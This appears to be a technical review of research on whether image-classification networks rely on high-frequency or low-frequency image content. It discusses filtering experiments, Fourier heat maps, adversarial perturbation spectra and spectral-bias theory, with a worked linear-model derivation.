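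Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, came closest to repeating the measurement, and they used the whole test set. They trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then tested it on each part separately:

| Cutoff radius | Accuracy on low-frequency parts | Accuracy on high-frequency parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.88% | 84.15% |
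| 8 | 33.77% | 45.44% |
| 12 | 83.03% | 23.56% |
| 16 | 91.51% | 10.17% |

At radius 12, the cutoff in the famous figure, the network is far more accurate on the low-frequency parts than on the high-frequency parts. It is right about the low-frequency part and wrong about the high-frequency part for at least 59% of the test images, which is the difference between the two accuracies. The opposite pattern, shown in the eight pictures, can occur in at most 17% of images. If errors on the two parts were independent, it would occur in about 4%, or 400 images. The two groups trained different networks, so the comparison is rough, but 600 such images would not be surprising even for a network that mostly used coarse content.

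The result reverses with a cutoff radius of 4. The network seems to depend most on frequencies between about 4 and 12 cycles, which count as "high" with this cutoff and "low" with the larger one.

In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) criticised earlier work for choosing cutoffs by intuition. They divided the CIFAR-10 spectrum into five bands with equal energy and removed one band at a time from the test images. Removing the third or fourth band reduced accuracy more than removing a lower one, which they suggested calling a "mid-frequency" bias. On a version of ImageNet with larger images, the lower bands mattered more. The accuracy curves had nearly the same shape for three families of convolutional networks, so the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results probably comes from the data.

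The fourth band gives the best evidence here that ordinarily trained networks rely on high-frequency patterns. People barely notice when it is removed from CIFAR-10 images, but removing it lowers the network's accuracy more than removing the coarsest band does. Part of that drop may occur only because filtered images differ from the training images.

### Training on one part of the spectrum

Wang and colleagues also trained new networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency parts of the training images, then tested them on unfiltered test images.

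| Cutoff radius | Trained on low-frequency parts | Trained on high-frequency parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

All eight networks reached between 94% and 99% accuracy on their own training images. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency patterns are much more "generalizable". Most of the figures in the right-hand column are close to the 10% that guessing would give, so a reader might conclude that high frequencies carry almost no information about the class.

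It does not show that, because the test is much harder for the networks in the right-hand column. Before training, Wang and colleagues rescaled the filtered images to the standard range of pixel values. Under the rough 1/f² assumptions above, the high-frequency part at radius 12 has about a third of the contrast of the whole image, so restoring normal contrast would make the fine patterns about three times stronger. In the test images, those patterns have their original, lower contrast. The test images also contain strong low-frequency content that was absent from the training images, so the network has not learned to ignore it. The change is much smaller for the low-frequency networks. At the same cutoff, their training images contain nearly nine-tenths of the energy, so rescaling hardly alters them, and the test images add only faint detail.

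A fair test of the presence claim needs test images filtered and rescaled in the same way as the training images. Networks do much better when the two match. Yin and colleagues, who matched them, reached about 50% accuracy on high-pass-filtered ImageNet images.

Lin and colleagues removed most of the mismatch in an experiment on CIFAR-10. They built each training image by combining the high-frequency part of one image with the low-frequency part of an image from a different class, and gave it the label of the high-frequency part. The training images therefore still contained low-frequency content, but that content no longer indicated the right class. They then tested the network on the high-frequency parts of unaltered test images. At radius 12, it labelled 64.20% of them correctly, compared with 15.86% for a network trained on ordinary images. At radius 16, which leaves only the corners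 of the spectrum, it scored 11.06%, about the same as guessing.

So the fine detail in clean CIFAR-10 images predicts the class, even beyond radius 12, and a network can learn to use it. Ordinary training leaves most of this information unused at that cutoff. As with the ImageNet result of Ramesh and colleagues, the information could come from legitimate detail or from accidental traces.

### True labels and shuffled labels

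Earlier researchers had found that a network can fit a training set even after its labels are shuffled at random. Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a network that can memorise its training images still learns something general when the labels are correct. They suggested that with true labels, the network first learns low-frequency patterns, because these predict the labels best and so reduce the loss fastest, and learns high-frequency patterns later. Shuffling destroys the link between low-frequency patterns and labels, so a network trained on shuffled labels should treat all frequencies alike.

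Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on true labels for 100 epochs and another on shuffled labels for 300, because the second needed longer to reach a comparable training accuracy. During training, they tested both networks on low-pass-filtered copies of the training images. After one epoch, the network trained on true labels correctly classified about 40% of the copies filtered with a cutoff radius of 4. The network trained on shuffled labels learned almost nothing that helped it classify these copies.

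The result for true labels is good evidence that networks learn coarse content first on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues saw the same order with a different method. The theory of learning order includes several possible explanations besides the one Wang and colleagues give.

The result for shuffled labels is harder to interpret. A network that has memorised individual pictures would not necessarily recognise heavily blurred copies, whichever frequencies it used to memorise them. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy only for low-frequency copies. They would also have needed to plot it for high-frequency copies to show that the network relied equally on low and high frequencies.

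### Training methods and robustness

Several common training techniques changed how much the network used high frequencies. Batch normalisation had a large effect. For each filter in the network, it takes the response z and rescales it using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that filter's responses over the current batch of images:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Batch normalisation divides each filter's responses by their standard deviation, so the small responses of a filter that detects a faint checkerboard become as large as those of a filter that detects broad patches of light. Wang and colleagues proposed that this makes weak high-frequency patterns easier to learn. In the terms used here, batch normalisation would raise the availability of fine patterns without changing their predictive value. Their network with batch normalisation classified both parts of the spectrum better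 than the base network, especially at radii 4 and 8.

They tested the explanation by training on only the low-frequency parts of the images, which have no faint fine patterns to amplify. Batch normalisation then helped less, and it sped up training least at radius 4. This result fits the explanation, but it is indirect evidence because filtering also makes the whole task harder.

Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, gave about the same overall accuracy as the base network but much higher accuracy on high-frequency parts. Lin and colleagues did not clearly reproduce this. With a ResNet-50, mixup raised accuracy on high-frequency parts from 40.96% to 42.43% at radius 8, but lowered it from 15.86% to 13.41% at radius 12. Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser than Adam, used high frequencies far more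 than those trained with the other optimisers they tested. Since many image classifiers use stochastic gradient descent together with batch normalisation, Wang and colleagues' base network may well depend less on fine detail than a typical classifier does.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to raise its loss, produced the opposite shift. Here the alterations changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The resulting network was less accurate on ordinary images and barely responded to the high-frequency part at radius 12 and 16, though it still responded to it at radius 4. Its first-layer filters were also smoother, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights, and smooth filters respond weakly to pixel values that alternate rapidly.

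If reliance on high frequencies were the main cause of adversarial weakness, smoothing an ordinary network's filters should remove much of that weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this by increasing each first-layer weight by the sum of its eight neighbours. Under a standard attack that could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, compared with 40.3% for the adversarially trained network. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Filtering high frequencies out of the input images stopped most attacks, but according to the blog post, this only hides the gradients that the attacker uses to construct them.

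*Frequency Regularization* (2025) still cites earlier work as reason to hope that pushing networks towards low frequencies will make them robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the phases outside a chosen frequency band, so that only that band still showed the object. Networks pushed towards low frequencies came to rely on them much more, but became only slightly more robust, if at all. Networks pushed towards the band that people use became less robust. Relying on high frequencies probably contributes to adversarial weakness, but these results make it unlikely to be the main cause.

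### What the authors claim

Wang and colleagues argue that nothing in ordinary training restricts a network to low frequencies, so it may end up using a mixture of low and high. In their post of September 2020, they wrote that they were "not claiming that the model itself has a tendency" to capture high frequencies. Later papers often do attribute such a bias to networks. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), for example, describes convolutional networks as "known to be biased toward high-frequency information".

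Their data fit this weaker statement. The paper doesn't support the preference claim, that networks favour fine patterns over equally predictive coarse ones, and the early learning of coarse content is evidence against it. So is a more recent result. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* removed one narrow frequency band at a time from CIFAR-10 test images and found that a ResNet-50 got most of its accuracy from the lower end of the spectrum. These results don't settle the preference claim, because none of the experiments matched the fine and coarse patterns for predictive value or contrast.

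The post also raises the possibility that high-frequency patterns are specific to one dataset, in which case a network that relies on them would do worse on similar pictures from elsewhere (the harm claim). *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) gives this some support. It trained a network to tell which of several large collections a picture came from using only the picture's high-frequency part, and the network was right 79.2% of the time. Low-frequency parts also gave high accuracy, so both contain traces of a picture's origin. These results don't show whether such traces make an object classifier fail on a new collection. Wang and colleagues didn't test this either, because they trained and tested each of their CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from the same collection.

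## Filtering images and adding noise at single frequencies

An experimenter can remove frequencies from the training images, the test images or both, and each choice tests something different. Filtering both sets identically measures how much information about the labels the remaining frequencies contain, which bears on the presence claim. Filtering only the test images measures how much accuracy an ordinarily trained network loses without those frequencies, which bears on the use claim. Filtering only the training images shows whether what a network learns from the remaining frequencies still works on unfiltered images.

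### The same objects with different Fourier statistics

Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio tried all of these combinations in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. They wanted to explain why networks that score so well on ordinary test sets still fail on tiny adversarial changes. They hypothesised that networks learn superficial regularities that the training and test images happen to share. To test this, they changed the Fourier statistics of images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, while keeping the objects recognisable.

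One version kept only low frequencies. The cutoff radius was 11 for CIFAR-10, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 frequencies, and 4.25 for SVHN, which keeps 61. For the other version, they drew a random mask that deleted each frequency in each colour channel with a probability of 10%, and applied the same mask to every image. They then trained networks with 92 or 200 layers on each version and tested them on all the versions. The 200-layer network had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

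| Training images | Whole test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly masked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly masked | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three versions | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The largest gap, 28 points, appeared when a network trained on randomly masked images was tested on low-pass filtered images. For networks trained on unaltered images, which is the relevant case here, the gap was 18 points, or 20 for the 92-layer network. On SVHN, the gap after ordinary training was only about 6 points.

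A network trained on low-pass images labelled 92.9% of them correctly, so less than two points of the 18-point drop come from information found only at frequencies beyond radius 11. The ordinary network lost the other 16 points even though the information it needed was still in the images. Either it had come to rely on fine detail it didn't need, or the filtered images were so unfamiliar that its later layers no longer worked properly.

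The network trained on all three versions could classify low-pass images, and its accuracy on unfiltered images barely fell. Jo and Bengio thought it had probably learned only a superficial tolerance for varied image statistics, rather than anything more abstract. Even so, the result shows that a network can learn to classify images that lack fine detail.

Jo and Bengio required a suitable filter to produce a noticeable gap, so the size of the gap doesn't estimate a typical effect. They also judged by looking at example pictures whether objects stayed recognisable. Later work supports their main figure. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the same cutoff with an ordinary ResNet-50 and got 78.1% accuracy on low-pass images. But the broader conclusion that networks learn surface regularities instead of higher-level content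 is too strong, because a network that still labels three-quarters of the low-pass images correctly has learned a good deal of coarse content.

### High frequencies on their own

Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and the test images of ImageNet, and much more severely. After strong low-pass filtering, the images looked like simple blobs of colour, but a network still labelled over 30% of them correctly. After strong high-pass filtering, a network labelled over 50% correctly, using content that people can barely see. The experimenters had to rescale each filtered image to a standard contrast to make that content visible in print.

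This is strong evidence for the presence claim, but it doesn't show that the fine detail adds much to the coarse content. Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a permanent filter in front of them. On ImageNet, one filter kept only the frequencies up to 22 cycles in each direction, about 4% of the total. The network trained with it reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a network given unfiltered images. The finest 96% of frequencies therefore added about five points to the accuracy reached with the coarser content alone.

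The corresponding network with a high-pass filter reached 75.0%, but this doesn't show that low-frequency content is equally dispensable, because the filter left most of it in place. By the paper's definition, the filter removed only the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or exactly down the image.

Wang and colleagues reported accuracy of 9% to 20% for networks trained on high-frequency parts, but they tested those networks on unfiltered images, so their result doesn't conflict with the accuracy above 50%. When Krishnamachari and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10, accuracy was also low, at about 15% for networks trained on high-pass images and 33% for those trained on a middle band.

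The mismatch matters much less in the other direction. When Jo and Bengio trained a network on low-pass filtered images, it did slightly better on whole images than on filtered ones.

### Ordinary networks on filtered test images

Filtering only the test images gives evidence about what ordinary networks use. Abello and colleagues used frequency bands of equal energy, and their results suggested a "mid-frequency" bias on CIFAR-10. They also ran their test on SVHN, ImageNet photographs of animals and a large set of faces.

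The paper's bands have equal total energy, but it defines a frequency's energy as the size of its coefficient, whereas this report uses the square of that size. A high band made up of many small coefficients therefore contributes less to the image's contrast than a low band with the same total, so deleting it changes the pixels less. This makes the CIFAR-10 result more striking, because deleting the fourth of five bands changed the images less than deleting the coarsest, yet did more damage.

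The second and third bands mattered most on SVHN, while the lower bands generally mattered most on the faces, as on ImageNet. But in every dataset, the higher bands caused more loss of accuracy per unit of change to the image. Network depth made little difference to these patterns. Abello and colleagues concluded that they had "no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias".

Large pretrained models also use some fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a transformer trained on about two billion images with captions. The blur halves the strength of a wave with about 17 cycles across the image and reduces one with 34 cycles to about 6% of its original strength. Across 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures, the model's accuracy fell from 78% to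 72%, the same as the average for people who saw them for a fifth of a second.

The fall on clean photographs may be larger than six points, because some of the distortions were noise, which blurring partly removes. The model's errors also became more like people's. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete agreement, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Some of this rise may have occurred because the model now made about as many errors as people did. Wolff and colleagues point out that two observers can agree closely about which images are hard only if their overall accuracy is similar. The rise still fits the idea that fine detail helped the unblurred model with pictures that people found hard.

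Models that answer questions about pictures may lose much of the finest detail before it reaches their language component. *ResVision* (2026) examined an image encoder that converts each region of 32 by 32 pixels into one token, a list of 2,048 numbers. The encoder's first step preserved waves up to the pixel grid's limit of 16 cycles per region. A reconstruction from the final token, however, captured at most half the variation for waves above 0.77 cycles per region (wavelengths shorter than about 42 pixels). The token could still indicate that a fine texture is present, because detecting a texture doesn't require preserving the exact position of each crest.

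Some of the high-frequency information that survives is clearly useful. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) removed the highest-frequency band from the image representations inside vision-language models, not from the images themselves. Performance fell most on reading text and charts, tasks that depend on fine strokes.

If relying on high frequencies made networks fragile, networks that use them well should do worse under changed conditions. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on the high-frequency parts of images by its accuracy on whole images. To their surprise, networks with higher scores tended to generalise better, although no single bias predicted performance on every kind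 of new image. This is only mild evidence against the idea that relying on high frequencies causes fragility, because the score measures how well a network can work from high frequencies alone, and such a network might rely on them less when the coarse content is present.

### Whether filtered images are merely unfamiliar

In any test that filters only the test images, accuracy may fall merely because the images are unlike those the network was trained on. For example, a network might associate missing fine detail with open sky and label blurred animals as aeroplanes.

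In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, participants with no training on filtered images recognised strongly low-pass ones fairly well, while networks trained only on unfiltered images did very poorly. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since people see blurred objects all their lives, through fog or at the edge of vision. But networks trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered images beat the participants by about 10 points on the most strongly filtered images, so the other networks did not fail because the filtered images contained too little information.

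Training on one kind of filtered image can help networks recognise objects in another kind. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* tested networks on band-pass images, which contain only one band of frequencies. Networks trained on both blurred and sharp images recognised objects across a wider range of bands, although they had not been trained on band-pass images.

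Training on filtered images changes both what a network has seen and what it uses, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a way to change what a network uses while showing it only whole images. They began with the input gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a tiny change in each pixel. Its Fourier transform G(u, v) gives the same information for each spatial frequency. The share of sensitivity at distance k from the centre of the spectrum is then

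$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

where r(u, v) is the distance of a frequency from the centre, rounded to a whole number. To push a network towards low frequencies, they added a penalty to its ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

N is the width of the image in pixels, so for CIFAR-10 the penalty covers all frequencies above about 5 cycles. They set λ to 0.5. Another version of the penalty pushed networks towards high frequencies by penalising sensitivity below N/3. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 test images, first unfiltered and then low-pass filtered with decreasing radius.

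| Training method | Whole images | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Pushed towards low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Pushed towards high frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| With random noise added | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

A filter of radius 5 keeps only 81 of the 1,024 frequencies. The ordinary network did little better than guessing on images filtered this way, while the network pushed towards low frequencies labelled 78.3% correctly. Three other kinds of convolutional network scored between 16% and 24% after ordinary training and between 67% and 69% with the penalty.

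The penalised network wasn't trained on filtered images either, so their absence from training is not enough to make a network fail. But the objection about unfamiliar images still stands, because a network that barely responds to high frequencies processes a filtered image much like an ordinary one. The comparison does show that the ordinary network's output depends heavily on frequencies beyond radius 5. The network could be using those frequencies as evidence for the correct class, or it could work properly only when images have their usual texture.

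The accuracy lost by ignoring fine detail is easier to interpret, because it is measured on whole images, which aren't unfamiliar to the network. A penalty that pushed a CIFAR-10 network towards low frequencies lowered its accuracy by nearly 8 points. Some of that loss may come from the penalty making training harder, so it is only a rough estimate of what the finer content contributes. On 25 ImageNet classes, the same penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.6% to 84.4%, while a penalty that spread sensitivity evenly over the spectrum raised it to 88.5%. This again suggests that CIFAR-10 networks need the highest frequencies in their small images more than ImageNet networks need the finest detail in larger ones.

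Swapping a frequency band between two images avoids leaving part of the spectrum empty. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) used such hybrids of grey CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network relied equally on both source images when the split between low and high frequencies was near 8 cycles.

### Adding one wave at a time

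Instead of removing frequencies, an experimenter can add a disturbance at each one and see which disturbances cause errors. Yin and colleagues took an image X and added a single wave:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is a wave at frequency (i, j), scaled so that its pixel values, taken as a single vector, have length 1. The number v sets the strength of the disturbance, and r is randomly +1 or −1. They disturbed each colour channel independently, measured the network's error rate over many images, and repeated this for every frequency. A Fourier heat map plots each error rate at its frequency's position in the Fourier spectrum, with low frequencies in the centre.

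On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors unless the added noise was at the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both made the network much more resistant to noise at high frequencies and somewhat less resistant at the very lowest. When stronger noise was confined to the lowest few frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

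The heat maps also help predict how networks respond to more realistic damage. Training with random noise raised accuracy under one type of scattered pixel noise from 54% to 83%, but lowered it from 90% to 72% in simulated fog and from 82% to 57% on pictures with reduced contrast. Fog and low contrast mainly change low frequencies. AutoAugment, which applies varied image transformations during training, improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 types of damage tested, so increasing resistance at one end of the frequency spectrum need not reduce it at the other.

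Researchers still use heat maps to study newer models. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applied them to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and to a version trained first on coarse image content. That version made fewer errors than the original over much of the spectrum but was more vulnerable to some mid-to-high frequencies.

An ordinary network's heat map may not show which patterns the network relies on, partly because the added waves are so large. On CIFAR-10, they had an L2 norm of 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for an invisible perturbation. The norm was the same at every frequency, although natural content is far weaker at high frequencies. If the power of natural images fell exactly as 1/f² and pixels had a standard deviation of 0.2, a wave of this size would be about twice as strong as the natural content at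 one cycle across the image, and more than 60 times as strong at the frequency of a one-pixel checkerboard. A network could therefore fail on a high-frequency wave without having used the faint natural pattern at that frequency.

Conversely, a network can apparently tolerate random noise in a frequency band while still depending on the regular image content there. In the table above, training with random noise barely raised accuracy on images filtered at radius 5, from 18.6% for the ordinary network to 19.5%. Yet Yin and colleagues found that similar training made networks much less sensitive to added high-frequency waves. The networks and noise schedules differed slightly, but the contrast is large.

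Yin and colleagues also report a case in which the heat map was misleading. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of the changes made by simulated fog. The network became more resistant to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog changes an image in a structured way that depends on the scene, and random noise with matching strengths does not reproduce that structure.

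Subramanian and colleagues noted that filtering an image and adding noise to it give different results in people, which is another reason to keep the two methods separate. Their experiments used added noise and measured which frequencies disrupt recognition. They found that adversarial training widened the range of frequencies at which noise disrupted a network, to nearly six octaves in one case, compared with one octave for people. The networks were still most sensitive to noise at low frequencies, so the wider range is compatible with the shift towards low frequencies in the heat maps.

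*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) measured sensitivity without using recognisable objects, by showing large vision models faint striped patches and band-limited noise. Several models, including DINOv2, responded less to low frequencies than to intermediate ones, perhaps because they had learned during training to discount gradual changes in lighting. Such a response shows that a model can detect a pattern, but the pattern may not help it recognise objects.

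### Why sensitivity differs between datasets

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet and to low frequencies on SVHN. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, offer a mathematical reason why sensitivity should depend on the data. They analyse a simplified convolutional network in which every layer is linear. A convolution multiplies each frequency of its input by a number, so the whole network amounts to one weight w(i, j) for each frequency. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights in every layer. For a network with L layers, one channel and one output, this is equivalent to the penalty

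$$\lambda L\sum_{i,j}|w(i,j)|^{2/L}$$

on the combined weights. A faint frequency needs a large weight to have the same effect on the output as a strong one, and the penalty makes large weights expensive. In deeper networks the exponent 2/L is smaller, which rewards using fewer frequencies. The theory therefore predicts that networks will be most sensitive where their training images have the most energy, and more so with greater depth or stronger weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues confirmed these predictions on ordinary, non-linear networks, including some trained on a high-pass-filtered version of CIFAR-10.

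Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the theory seems to conflict with the high-frequency sensitivity that Krishnamachari and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Part of the conflict arises because Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the sensitivity over all frequencies at the same distance from the centre of the spectrum, whereas Godfrey and colleagues average it. In a 32-by-32 image, roughly a hundred frequencies lie at distance 16 but only eight at distance 1. A network equally sensitive to every frequency would therefore look strongly biased towards high frequencies under the sum but not under the average. The sum is appropriate for measuring how much a whole band matters, and the average for comparing single patterns.

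### The spectrum of adversarial perturbations

Yin and colleagues attacked every test image and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. For an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over the spectrum, so they had a much larger share of high frequencies than natural images do but were not concentrated there. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations had mostly low frequencies, much like natural images. These results count against the view, held by many researchers, that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency, which would suggest that networks are weakest in the fine detail that people cannot see.

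Li and colleagues measured this more precisely by finding the halfway point, the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. For an evenly spread perturbation on a 32-by-32 image, it would be near 13 cycles. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 images, it was about 14 cycles, a slight tilt towards high frequencies. For a network trained to represent images more as the mouse visual cortex does, it was about 10. In a larger group of networks, those with lower halfway points needed larger perturbations before they made errors.

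These spectra largely reflect how attackers build perturbations. Standard attacks follow the input gradient, so they put their energy at the frequencies where the network's output changes fastest. Krishnamachari and colleagues confirmed that the attack's spectrum closely matched each network's measured sensitivity and moved to the middle frequencies when they shifted the network's sensitivity there. An attack can therefore use a high-frequency pattern that never occurs in natural photographs.

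The spread of the perturbations across frequencies also explains why removing high frequencies from the input is a poor defence. Several groups had proposed JPEG compression for this, assuming it would delete the perturbation and keep the object. But as Yin and colleagues point out, an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker who knows about the compression can look for errors at the frequencies it preserves.

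## Which patterns are learned first, and why

Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images learn coarse content before fine detail, as Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found. This order has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about a fine pattern that predicts the label as accurately as a coarse one does.

### Spectral bias in theory and in image classifiers

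The best-known explanation is spectral bias, which concerns function frequency, not spatial frequency. A network needs large weights to change its output rapidly, and training usually starts with small weights and enlarges them gradually. Rahaman and colleagues saw the weights grow as their network fitted the faster sine waves. When they added random noise to a trained network's weights, its fit to the fast waves worsened most, which suggests that fitting rapidly changing functions requires many weights to have precise values.

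Xu and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. A smooth curve contains little high-frequency content. For nearly all settings of sufficiently small weights, the error at a low function frequency therefore contributes more to each weight's update than the error at a higher one, so the low-frequency error shrinks sooner.

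This is harder to check on images, because a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input variables, too many to compute its full Fourier transform. Xu and colleagues reduced each image to a single number, its position along the direction in which the dataset varies most. They treated the label as a function of that number and tracked the network's error at each frequency during training. Networks fitted the low frequencies first on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a second method, which averaged labels over similar images, they found that VGG16, a larger convolutional network, also fitted low frequencies first.

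Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave to the labels of MNIST digits and observed when the network began to fit it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended this method to CIFAR-10's ten classes. They moved some of the probability in each label from the correct class to all ten classes equally:

$$\bar y=y\,\big(1-S(X)\big)+\tfrac{1}{10}S(X),\qquad S(X)=\alpha\big(1+\sin(2\pi f\,(\|X\|-m))\big)$$

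Here y is the original label, written as a list of ten probabilities, and ‖X‖ is the length of the image treated as a vector of pixel values. The constant m is the average length, α sets the strength of the wave, and f is its function frequency. Networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently fast ones within 250 epochs. Wider networks fitted a given wave more easily.

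Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also blended pairs of test images in small steps and recorded how the network's output changed. During training on CIFAR-10, the output became smoother between images of the same class and changed more sharply between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. A good classifier therefore needs some high function frequencies at the boundaries between classes.

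None of this shows which spatial frequencies a network learns first. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) states that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, in both senses of "frequency". That may be true of photographs, but the claim about spatial frequency needs a separate explanation.

One experiment by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues does connect the two. Their networks fitted a wave in the labels most easily when it varied along a direction of low spatial frequency. They offer three possible explanations without choosing between them. First, low spatial frequencies are common in photographs, so the training images sample those directions more densely. Second, high frequencies have smaller amplitudes, so photographs vary less along them and may cover only a small part of the wave. Third, the convolutional design may favour low frequencies,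 whatever the data.

How easily a network learns a high-frequency pattern also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to learn a high-frequency wave along it. The task became easier as they added petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary rapidly along a curve that winds back and forth. If photographs occupy a similarly winding region of image space, spectral bias may limit networks less than experiments with simple sine waves suggest.

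### Why faint content takes longer to learn

A more general theory uses the neural tangent kernel to cover both function frequency and amplitude. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on image x′ changes the output on image x. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training splits into separate directions, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and that a network learns each at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For data spread evenly over a sphere, the smoothest functions have the largest eigenvalues, which gives the usual spectral bias. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) suggests using the term more broadly to mean a bias towards the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

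A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so its kernel is the dot product x·x′. The kernel's largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which the images vary most. Photographs vary most at low spatial frequencies, so a linear model learns these first. Every function the model can represent is equally simple, and spatial frequency affects the order only through amplitude.

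The relevant amplitude here is the size of a pattern in the input, whereas the amplitudes in Rahaman and colleagues' sine experiment were those of the target, the output the network had to produce.

### Two perfect predictors of different sizes

A small calculation shows how strong the effect of amplitude can be. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and every image consists of one coarse and one fine pattern whose signs both match the label:

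$$x=y\,(a_L\,p_L+a_H\,p_H)$$

The patterns p_L and p_H, with amplitudes a_L and a_H, have length 1 and are perpendicular, as any two different waves are. Either pattern alone is enough to determine the label. The amplitudes measure only content tied to the label, so shuffling the labels, as Wang and colleagues did, would reduce both to nearly zero without changing the images.

Let the model be f(x) = w·x, with all weights starting at zero, and let training reduce half the squared error in infinitely small steps, a process called gradient flow. Writing u for the combined pattern a_L p_L + a_H p_H, the weights change at the rate

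$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(1-w\cdot u)\,u$$

The weights always move along u, so w = c(t)u for some number c(t). Solving for it gives

$$c(t)=\frac{1-e^{-(a_L^2+a_H^2)\,t}}{a_L^2+a_H^2}$$

and the output on an image is

$$f(x)=y\,c(t)\,\big(a_L^2+a_H^2\big)$$

The coarse pattern contributes the a_L² term and the fine pattern the a_H² term, so their contributions stay in the ratio a_L² to a_H² throughout training. The amplitudes are squared because each pattern's contribution is its weight times its amplitude, and the weight is itself proportional to the amplitude.

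In a typical photograph, a wave with ten cycles across the image has about a tenth of the amplitude of a wave with one cycle. With amplitudes of 10 and 1, the fine pattern contributes only 1/101 of the output, or about 1%, even though it predicts the class perfectly. If a test image combines the coarse pattern of one class with the fine pattern of the other, the output is 99/101 ≈ 0.98 in favour of the coarse pattern's class.

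More training doesn't teach the model any more of the fine pattern, because no error is left to correct. If the two patterns carried independent information that the output needed, the model would learn each at a rate proportional to its squared amplitude. It would take 100 times as long to learn the fine pattern, but it would eventually learn both. Amplitude therefore affects the final result only when the patterns are redundant.

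Dividing each frequency component by its standard deviation across the dataset removes this disadvantage. Both patterns in this example then have an amplitude of 1, and each supplies half of the output. The rescaled images contain the same information, and the model and its training are unchanged.

### Adding the rest of the photograph

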